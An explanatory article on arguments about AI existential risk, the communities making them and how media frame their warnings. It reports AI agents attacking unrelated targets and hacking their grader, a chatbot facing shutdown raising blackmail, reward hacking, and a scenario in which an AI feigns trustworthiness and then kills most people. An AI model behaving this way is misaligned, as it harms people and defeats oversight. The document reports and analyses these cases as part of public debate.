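# How popular media portray AI risk and the people who warn about it

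## The argument about AI danger and the people who make it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently end human control over the future. The AI safety community, a loose group of researchers, charities, activists and writers, tries to prevent this and other severe harms. Over roughly two decades, it has grown from an argument among academics and internet forum users into a field with its own laboratories, funders and lobbyists. Newspapers, podcasts and politicians give conflicting descriptions of its warnings, calling them a sober alert, the creed of an apocalyptic cult, a sales pitch, a grab for power or a hoax.

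### The core argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend. The argument runs from very capable AI to loss of human control in four premises, each with a standard objection:

1. AI systems may come to exceed human abilities in work that brings power, such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion. *Objection:* nobody has a sound method for predicting when this will happen, or whether it will.
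2. The aims of such systems may differ from those their makers intended. *Objection:* language models already grasp what people mean, so crude misreadings of an instruction should become rarer.
3. Many different aims would give a system reason to gain resources and resist correction. *Objection:* power may be useful to a system without the system pursuing it, least of all at any cost.
4. A capable system that sought power could be hard to stop. *Objection:* people design, test and deploy these systems, and can correct failures before they grow.

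These premises are a shorter version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. The full argument has six premises. The extra ones are that there will be strong incentives to build such systems and that a permanent loss of control would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith also limits the argument to systems that make and carry out plans, model the world well enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power. The argument does not require consciousness or malice, and Carlsmith does not treat a sudden leap in capability as essential, although popular versions of the story often feature one.

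Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and arrived at about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070. A year later he had raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. To illustrate the calculation with made-up numbers, if each of six premises has a 60 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold is 0.6 to the sixth power, or just under 5 percent. So a person can doubt every premise and still think the danger is large enough to work on. A critic can answer the whole argument by showing that any one premise is almost certainly false, even if the earlier ones hold.

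On the first premise, the complaint about forecasting is fair. Landau-Taylor (2025) argued in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that predictions of superintelligence rest on technologists' intuitions, which have a poor record of predicting breakthroughs. But uncertainty about dates is no reason to think the systems are far off, and progress has since sped up. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI.

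The second premise starts from how engineers train these systems. They reward a measurable stand-in for what they want, and a system can earn the reward without doing what they want. Thorstad (2026) gives several examples in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critical study of the argument. One simulated agent earned rewards for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomato plants, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

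Thorstad objects that these were very simple systems. For contrast, Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine itself a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence of what the model understands, but weaker evidence of how it would act. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), had already pointed out that a system may know what people wanted and still not do it.

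There is now also some evidence from how AI systems behave. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents running on OpenAI models carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. The damage was small, however, and Amodei's claim that such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months is a forecast.

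Philosophers have argued most over the third premise, which they call instrumental convergence. Money and staying switched on are useful for almost any plan. The philosopher Nick Bostrom therefore proposed in 2012 that intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones. Turner proved that, under reasonably broad conditions, gaining power and resources is the best way to pursue most objectives. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) rated this theoretical case as relatively strong and the empirical evidence at the time as weak.

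Thorstad thinks the theory is weaker than it looks, because it runs three claims together:

- Power would help an agent reach many different goals.
- Many agents would therefore pursue power.
- Many agents would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Only the last claim supports a prediction of catastrophe, and it does not follow from the first. Thorstad draws a comparison with robbing a bank. Almost everyone could use the money, but most people also care about fairness, the law and the welfare of others. The comparison exposes a real gap in the argument, but it does not show that future systems will have similar scruples. People who agree about the logic can still disagree about how much proof to demand before taking precautions.

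The obvious response to the fourth premise is to switch off a misbehaving system. Turner replies that a system smarter than its operators would foresee the attempt and prepare for it. Carlsmith makes a related point by contrasting such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. Writers on AI risk often point out that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans, who are more intelligent. Carlsmith gives one of the better counterarguments, that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. Humans will control much of how AI develops, though it remains open whether they will control enough of it.

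### The people who make it

Critics often call anyone who finds this argument persuasive a "doomer", a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction. Landau-Taylor, who apologizes for using the word, explains that opponents coined it and that the people it describes have never agreed on a name of their own. They tried "AI safety" and then "AI alignment", but dropped each when others adopted it for smaller concerns. The label covers at least five groups with different histories.

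The rationalist community formed in the late 2000s around the website LessWrong and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had already founded a research institute on AI danger. Its members set out to improve human reasoning in general, and they developed much of the early form of the argument above in their debates.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The movement's early causes included malaria prevention and the welfare of farm animals. AI became prominent later, particularly among members who give great weight to future generations. In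 a 2024 survey of the movement, 70 percent of respondents leaned left, about 69 percent were men, and the average age was 32.

AI safety research became a recognisable profession in companies and universities in the mid-2010s. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he began working on AI's risks in 2016, well before Anthropic existed. Stanford and Carnegie Mellon now have centres for the subject, and Britain and the United States set up government institutes. Many people in these jobs are effective altruists, and many others are engineers who treat safety as part of making a product work.

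The movement for a pause is newer, dating from 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a halt to giant AI experiments, and groups such as PauseAI took up the cause. Many safety researchers inside companies disagree with the movement's demands. Amodei still holds that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

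Some prominent scientists reached similar conclusions after careers spent on other work. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the methods behind modern AI, both voiced serious concern in 2023. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), by a well-known rationalist writer, cites a survey in which many AI researchers without company ties shared the worry.

The first three groups overlap heavily in people and money. Landau-Taylor gives the most detailed account, as an opponent who wants to show that the movement sped up the technology it fears:

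- Peter Thiel, a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, met a founder of the AI company DeepMind at one of its events and became the company's first investor.
- Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference, months before they co-founded OpenAI.
- Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and its leader Holden Karnofsky received a seat on OpenAI's board.
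- Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI with her brother Dario to found Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic then took $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major EA donor whom a court later convicted of fraud.

Less partisan reporting supports part of this. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, also reports the OpenAI donation and notes that *Time* found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders. But Scribner adds that neither Amodei sibling has identified as an effective altruist. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in January 2026 Dario Amodei criticised "doomerism" for language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". People connected by money and friendship still disagree about whether anyone should be building these systems.

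### One event, five frames

Framing is a standard tool in communication research for comparing rival accounts of the same thing. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) writes that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". A full frame defines a problem, diagnoses a cause, makes a moral judgement and suggests a remedy. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American news, which treated certain foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side.

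A frame's omissions can matter as much as what it includes. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72 percent preferred saving 200 people for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, only 22 percent chose the certain outcome.

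The events of September 2026 show how widely portrayals of AI risk can differ. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public post that accused Anthropic and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". In *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, Solnit (2026) wrote that someone had "pulled the fire alarm on AI", and noted that others suspected a publicity stunt. On 12 September Amodei published the essay calling for slower development, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably. Two days later President Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax, in posts that ABC News quotes in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

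Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, responded to the warnings with a history of the rationalists that opens with a section titled "The prophet". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, examined what Anthropic stood to gain. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had explained the view of AI as an ordinary technology more fully a year earlier, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, so the last row below applies their general position to the event.

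| Frame | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, as in Amodei | AI's abilities are outrunning the means to control it | Commercial racing, and AI that helps build its successors | Building too fast is reckless | Outside evaluators inside companies, shared limits, international coordination |
| Cult, as in Duncan | A community with a troubling history wants public trust | Salvation stories and abusive practices among the rationalists | Its alumni have yet to earn that trust | Scrutiny of those who offer to check AI |
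| Sales pitch, as in Karpf | An AI company is shaping its own oversight | Commercial ambition, including a planned stock market listing | The plan is self-serving, even if sincere | Government enforcement and legal liability |
| Hoax, as in Trump's posts | Panic about AI endangers America's lead over China | A "SICK conspiracy" | Those who spread it act in bad faith | No new rules, and a strong president |
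| Ordinary technology, as in Narayanan and Kapoor | Accidents, misuse and disruption, as with earlier technologies | The way people and institutions use AI | Alarm about superintelligence is misplaced | Ordinary regulation and greater resilience |

Real articles don't fit neatly into the table's rows. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, whereas Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, treats human extinction by AI as a story the industry has imposed. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, combines the cult and hoax frames: he grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" but describes the resignation as part of a media strategy by an organised ideological group. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports a similar theory from Trump's adviser David Sacks, who blames a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Pinker (2026), in *Will We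 All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguishes AI safety from AI doom, a distinction missing from several of these frames.

The frames differ most in the column of causes. The warning and ordinary-technology frames place the cause in AI and how people build and use it, so they conflict directly on the four premises. The cult, sales-pitch and hoax frames place it in the people who make the argument, and a reader could accept any of these frames without learning whether any premise is true. These frames can even lead to opposite conclusions from the same fact. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Karpf saw nothing puzzling, because Anthropic already follows most of the rules Amodei wants.

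## How popular media present the warnings

People are more likely to encounter the core argument in a magazine essay, a story set in the near future or a sponsored video than as a list of premises, and each format leaves out some of the argument. Safety groups turned to popular media fairly recently, after wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 article in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

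### An essay and a single sentence

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that he had not signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little. His essay covers all four premises in a few paragraphs: AI may soon become smarter than people, nobody knows how to make it care about them, without that care it would see humans as "made of atoms it can use for something else", and people would lose to it as surely as a child loses at chess to a top computer program. The third premise gets the least support, because the remark about atoms doesn't explain why so many different goals would lead an AI to seize resources.

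Yudkowsky dramatises how fast and strange an AI opponent would be. He asks readers to picture an alien civilisation that thinks millions of times faster than humans and emails DNA sequences to laboratories to build artificial life. He also quotes a message from his partner in which she mentions a child's lost tooth and her fear that things are moving too fast. He is nearly certain that everyone would die if anyone built such a system under present conditions, calling this "the obvious thing that would happen". Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent, which he later raised to more than 10, is far lower, although it also allows for the possibility that nobody builds such systems by 2070.

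The essay called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky added that diplomats should rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of one.

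Much of the coverage focused on enforcement. Vice summed up the essay as a choice between two disasters in its headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. In Truthdig's *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'*, Émile Torres, a former advocate of the movement's ideas who became one of its fiercest critics, described the essay as a call for military strikes even at the risk of nuclear war. Torres also quoted a later exchange in which Yudkowsky, asked how many people may die to prevent AGI, answered that enough should survive to form a viable population. Some effective altruists were alarmed too. One commenter under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a copy of the essay on the movement's forum, took it as a reason to reject the kind of moral arithmetic that justifies extreme acts.

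Yudkowsky replied within two days that he had proposed conventional strikes, not nuclear ones, and that the nuclear risk came from possible retaliation. He distinguished lawful force under a treaty from private violence, and argued that anyone who proposes a law should be frank about the force behind it. The distinction is real, and retellings that imply a nuclear first strike are wrong. But Vice's headline fairly describes his ranking, since he did consider nuclear war less bad than extinction by AI. It omits his reason, which is that people would survive a nuclear war but not the AI. Torres knew that Yudkowsky had ruled out nuclear first strikes, and replied that this hardly matters if billions die in the war that follows. Whether the proposal is monstrous or prudent therefore depends heavily on how likely the core argument is to be true, and few readers of a news story about airstrikes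 would have learned much about that.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, took nearly the opposite approach with its *Statement on AI Risk*, a 22-word sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains none of the four premises, and no story, date or probability. Its preamble gives a modest purpose, to open up discussion and show how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. Hinton, Bengio, Bill Gates and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

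Stronger versions of the sentence soon appeared. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which sounds like a comparison of size, though the signatories had agreed only on a priority. Two years later, *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the effective altruism forum, described them as having said that AI posed a "significant" risk of extinction. Many of them may well believe that, but it is not in the sentence they signed.

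A columnist argued in Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) that the short letter's lack of detail suited company leaders, because it "bigs up the perceived power of the technology" and commits them to nothing. That plausibly explains why executives found the letter easy to sign, but not why university scientists with no product to sell also signed it.

### AI 2027

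*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents the argument as a story with dates. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the group's material to make it lively. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that speed up its own research, while China steals secrets and tries to catch up. The story covers all four premises but gives by far the most detail on the growth of abilities. On the second premise, it explains that OpenBrain can list the values it wants its AI to have but cannot check whether training has instilled them. In the "race" ending, which Pinker quotes at the start of his attack on the scenario, the AI waits until people trust it and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. In the other ending, the company slows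 down and humans survive.

Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's round-up of reactions, and the scenario's authors appeared on programmes as different as the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and Glenn Beck's conservative talk show. Eli Lifland, another co-author, said in episode 50 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026) that the response was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He also thinks the title led many readers to focus on one year.

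AI 2027 made a less definite forecast than its title suggests. The year 2027 was the mode, the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, and its authors' medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50 percent chance, were later. The two can differ because a story told one likely step at a time leaves out every unlikely interruption. Its authors give the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30 percent chance. The most likely story includes none of them, but if they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.7 cubed, or about 34 percent, so at least one delay is more likely than not.

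*AI 2027* also forecasts the speed of AI progress. Over the course of 2027, its AIs go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything. It calls this pace "roughly our median guess" and says the real pace might be up to five times slower or faster.

The table shows the dates by which the two lead forecasters thought AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving. By AGI they mean AI that can match or beat the best human experts at almost every kind of intellectual work. The forecasts made up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

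| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median had in fact been 2027 while the group was writing, and he moved it to 2028 two months before publication.

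When the later dates came out, several newspapers reported that doomsday had been delayed. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted 2027 with a new estimate of the early 2030s for AI that can code autonomously. The AI Futures Project objected that such stories compared the mode (the most likely year) of an old forecast with the output of a new model, and treated Lifland's settings in that model as Kokotajlo's view. On the correct comparison, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by two to three years. The group admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently, so the journalists' mistake was easy to make.

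Three months later, the forecasts moved earlier instead of later, because AI had improved at programming faster than the group expected. Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI good enough at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it.

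In August 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts slightly again and judged that real events were moving at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. At 75 percent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group thought its section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", had held up very well. It found no sign of the predicted merger of China's AI projects under state direction. Its largest numerical error was overestimating how many Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem.

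The group also said its dates now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. This is reasonable to forecast, but it makes the dates harder to test, because a delay caused by new laws would not count against them. By late November, with the year in the title still not begun, the AI Futures Project had published no newer timeline.

### A bestseller and its reviewers

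*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, was published in September 2025 and reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. The book argues for the whole chain of premises, but its title presents the conclusion as a certainty. The title also gives no date, so it can't be proved wrong by a date passing, as a forecast can. Richard Korzekwa, who helped with the launch, conceded that the title was "pretty intense" and conveyed a lot of confidence, in a comment reproduced in Zvi's *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*.

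Some reviewers responded mainly to the authors and their tone. Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual in the *New York Times*, according to the entry *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on Kris Yotam's wiki. In the *New Statesman*, *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025) accused Yudkowsky of mixing up an old human obsession with death and a modern fear of a "techno-deity". Neither criticism shows that a premise is false. *The end is nigh*, a review in *The Spectator*, also insulted the book ("third-rate sci-fi") but raised a serious objection to the remedy: military strikes on AI projects could start a nuclear war that would destroy humanity before AI did.

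The most direct criticism of the book's argument came largely from people who already followed the subject. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book less coherent than the authors' earlier writing, with "premises that aren't fully explained". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objected to the book's certainty about matters that remain open. The reviewer on the effective altruism forum had hoped for a detailed account of how modern AI works and why current safety methods are likely to fail, and was disappointed. These readers thought the book had made its case badly, though they did not object to taking the danger seriously.

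Friendlier reviewers often praised the message but had reservations about the delivery. David Shariatmadari of the *Guardian* called the book "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow", while the critic in Transformer's *Book Review* had hoped for a wake-up call but found the book a chore. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, recalled asking Yudkowsky's institute what it could offer a funder that its rivals could not, and being told "moral clarity". Alexander wrote that most people in AI safety, himself included, are "uncertain and confused". A reader who knows the field only from this book would therefore overestimate how sure its members are. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* thought the only question that mattered was whether the book's central claim was correct.

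### Film, politics and paid creators

In 2026 the warning spread further through video. One of the people presenting it was Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer whose nonprofit, Palisade Research, studies how AI can evade human control. He appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders in a viral video on the threat of superhuman AI, and featured prominently in the YouTube trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc*, which had 5.8 million views by April. Both cover the first and last steps of the argument, that AI may surpass people and that people may then be unable to control it. The steps in between, why an AI's aims would go wrong and why it would seek power, are harder to film.

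Ladish told the Inquirer that he had learned to simplify his warnings. Strangers in bars and airports did not understand "mesa-optimizers", a technical term for systems that acquire aims of their own during training, so he began telling them "I think we might all die", and they wanted to hear more. That wording is much less certain than the book's title. The film's full title, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, mixes hope with dread.

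Sanders gave the issue a place in left-wing politics, but it also has supporters on the right. A spokesman for the Future of Life Institute said that Sanders, Ralph Nader, Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck were fighting for the same thing. These allies do not necessarily expect extinction. The declaration that brought several public figures together has headings such as "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies", which someone worried only about jobs could endorse.

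Safety groups also pay for videos, and the article in The Philadelphia Inquirer describes several arrangements:

- The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects since 2025 and plans to spend $100,000 a month.
- ControlAI, a British nonprofit, had just over 8,000 views for everything on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration brought 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the science programme *SciShow* brought 1.8 million.
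- The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60 percent of their output dealt with AI's effects on society. Automation at work counted, as did catastrophe.

The article gives no disclosure rules for these arrangements, so it is unclear how much viewers learn about who paid. Presenters of funded videos do not always agree with the warnings. Hank Green, who presents *SciShow*, said he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone, and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his own channel with people of differing views. Industry-backed political groups are also paying to spread the opposite message.

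The sponsored videos vary widely in content. Some offer evidence relevant to the first two premises by explaining how researchers measure AI progress or showing existing systems behaving unexpectedly. ControlAI's partners have also used titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, described how a more alarming title brought him more viewers. Few people watched his video on an Anthropic test where a chatbot, facing shutdown, raised the possibility of using blackmail to stay switched on. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. He selected the most frightening element and made it stand out, which is framing in Entman's sense, but he did not invent it. Spartz has since moved towards stories of AI takeover because, he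 said, they evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

### Objections to alarm

One worry is that such material breeds despair or even violence. Kraus opens his review with Yudkowsky's post of 1 April 2022, presented partly as a joke, which announced that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". A year later Yudkowsky added to his *Time* essay that he did not expect anyone to adopt his plan and expected "that we all die". Someone who believes this may see little reason to act. After a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", and an online account in the suspect's name had posted about the book. But a single attack is weak evidence of how a bestseller usually affects its readers, and OpenAI has an interest in its critics being quieter. Yudkowsky had also explicitly rejected private violence in 2023.

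The best answer to the charge of despair is to give people something to do. Yudkowsky himself took hope from hearing that outsiders who had just learned of the danger tended to say that perhaps nobody should build AGI. The AI Futures Project wrote a second ending for its scenario, and in July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls the least bad plan it knows of.

Other critics say that talk of extinction crowds out remedies for harms that already exist. Fortune's columnist made this complaint about the 2023 statement, citing propaganda and bias among those harms. Merve Hickok, who leads a nonprofit working on fairness in AI, told the Inquirer that funding for the opposing camps has polarised policymakers just when civil rights need more attention. The effect on the public looks smaller. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that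 people rank existential risk last among their concerns about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships. Hickok could still be right about policymakers, since they have limited time and the donors targeted them first.

Karpf, discussing Adam Becker's critique of Silicon Valley futurism in *Book Review*, also complains that rationalists dress up their reasoning in probabilities that are "completely made up". The forecasts behind AI 2027 do rest on judgement. In the AI 2027 team's simplest model, Kokotajlo estimates that AI already makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that the automated coder arrives when they are 20 times as fast. The extra speed must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026, giving a date of spring 2028. If AI makes programmers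 only 1.04 times as fast today, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

An earlier model had a worse flaw. Peter Johnson, a reader, pointed out that it assumed growth would accelerate so sharply that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. Its developers admitted that they had built this part quickly and crudely, but defended the underlying trend.

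They generally reply that vague predictions are worse because nobody can check them. Anyone who disagrees with Kokotajlo's inputs can replace them and see how the forecast changes, which is impossible with a phrase like "before long". This is a good defence of publishing the numbers, but a weaker defence of putting one in the title.

The same choice of title made the forecast vulnerable when its dates slipped. A warning tied to a particular year loses credibility if the year passes without the predicted event, even if the danger is real and comes later, and critics can then dismiss it as a failed prophecy. The forecasters deserve more credit than that comparison suggests. They published their revisions, graded their own predictions, and moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. They also invited sceptics to bet against them. Diego Basch accepted, and will win $100 if AI has not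 reached the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028.

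## How the cult comparison is put together

In June 2014, before most people had heard of AI risk, a commenter on the discussion site MetaFilter complained in the thread *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* that LessWrong worships a leader (Yudkowsky), a scripture (his Harry Potter fan fiction) and "techno-Gods" (all-powerful AIs). That comment already contains the core of the cult comparison. Later versions add private jargon, shared houses and unusual relationships, large donations, and a frightening secret idea. Each element is based on a fact from which readers are left to infer something worse.

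### The pieces and the inferences

Yudkowsky looks like a prophet partly because he set out to create a following. In *Conversation Among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, Davis published emails and transcripts of three people with long histories in the community talking to Metz, a *New York Times* technology reporter who was writing a book about it. According to Metz, Yudkowsky once told a mailing list that he lacked the people he needed to build safe AI and that every movement needs a book. A few years later he wrote a book on rational thinking. Taylor, a former employee of Yudkowsky's institute, remembered a senior figure telling her that humanity would not have a chance without him personally.

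A reader will probably infer that members believe in the danger because Yudkowsky does, which is partly right. Davis and Taylor agreed that early members took up AI risk because they already followed Yudkowsky. But Davis, who now disagrees with Yudkowsky about a lot, said the danger still seems real to him because he can check that part of the argument himself.

The scripture in the comparison is usually the Sequences, Yudkowsky's very long series of essays on reasoning. Members recite from it at gatherings, according to SFist's *NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group* (2025), and they argue about what it means, which Davis conceded is religion-like. The comparison implies that they accept it on faith. Davis suggested testing this by reading the text to see whether it appeals to reasoning and experiments or to divine revelation. Metz answered that many readers find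 it almost mystical in places, and Taylor agreed, mentioning its talk of "the way of the Void". But a text can sound mystical without being presented as revealed truth. Davis's test can show what the text appeals to, but not how much authority its keenest readers give it.

The idea of AGI as god or apocalypse has a firmer basis, because some people in the community expect either near-paradise or extinction. The encyclopedia article *Roko's basilisk* quotes Anna Salamon, director of the Center for Applied Rationality, as saying this all-or-nothing outlook was "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* places AI doomers in the long history of millennialism, the belief in a coming transformation after which everything will be different, and cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted apocalypses. Readers can easily conclude that this prediction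 will fail like the others. The list is a good reason to be suspicious of anyone who announces the end of the world, but it is a flawed measure of how often such warnings come true, because nobody would be left to add a correct prediction of extinction.

Jargon makes a group seem closed off. A commenter on Davis's *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven* complains that Metz has never engaged with the community "on simulacrum level 1", which roughly means on whether its claims are literally true. But sometimes the writer makes an ordinary term look strange. Aaronson (2021) pointed out in *A grand anticlimax* that Metz, in an earlier article, put quotation marks around "Bayesian reasoning", a standard term in statistics for revising beliefs as evidence comes in.

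Many rationalists around San Francisco share houses, and the community is unusually open about sexuality and gender. Readers who know how cult leaders have used communal living can take these facts as signs of a cult. One of the few things Metz's article reported about Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, was that he had stayed in a rationalist group house. He had spent about two nights there with his wife and children. Some groups face serious allegations of abuse, but sharing a house in an expensive city is very weak evidence of abuse.

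Donations bring to mind a leader who lives off his followers. But large sums also went to organizations such as OpenAI, which received a grant from Open Philanthropy. Grants like that raise fair questions about who gains influence over AI companies, but these are different from questions about whether followers are being exploited.

### Jokes and a forbidden idea

Rationalists made the religious comparison themselves well before 2014. In 2005 Davis, then 17, wrote in a diary that dreams of a technological utopia "are a lot like religious stories of salvation", except more plausible. Yudkowsky wrote an essay in 2008 called *Is Humanism a Religion-Substitute?*, and LessWrong members had a running joke that he had superhuman powers. In one version, which a member repeated in the 2014 thread *[Link] Another LessWrongers are crazy article*, everyone is living in "a figment of Eliezer Yudkowsky's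 imagination". Davis sometimes calls the AI risk movement a "robot cult".

Metz defended himself to Davis in October 2025 by saying that people in the community often make the analogy themselves but get very upset when he writes a story in which an outsider makes it. He has a point about the double standard, although insiders know how seriously to take the joke and most newspaper readers don't. Denying the charge doesn't help much either, since the familiar reply is that a cult would say exactly that. A commenter on *No, Rationalism Is Not a Cult* mentions this reply and answers that an actual cult would attack its accuser.

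The frightening secret came from LessWrong too. In 2010 a user called Roko proposed a thought experiment now known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance. In outline, it goes like this:

1. A future superintelligence that wanted to do good would want people to build it as early as possible, because it could then help more of them.
2. It could not change the past, but people in the past could try to predict how it would behave.
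3. If they predicted that it would torture anyone who had thought of it and not helped to build it, some of them would help out of fear.
4. The AI would therefore have a reason to be the kind of agent that carries out such threats, and the threat would apply only to people who had heard the argument.

The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* explains Roko's argument through Newcomb's paradox. In the paradox, a highly reliable predictor puts money in boxes according to which ones it expects a player to take. The player chooses after the boxes are filled, yet the choice still seems to affect what is in them. Roko's argument relies on a similar link between a decision and an earlier prediction of it.

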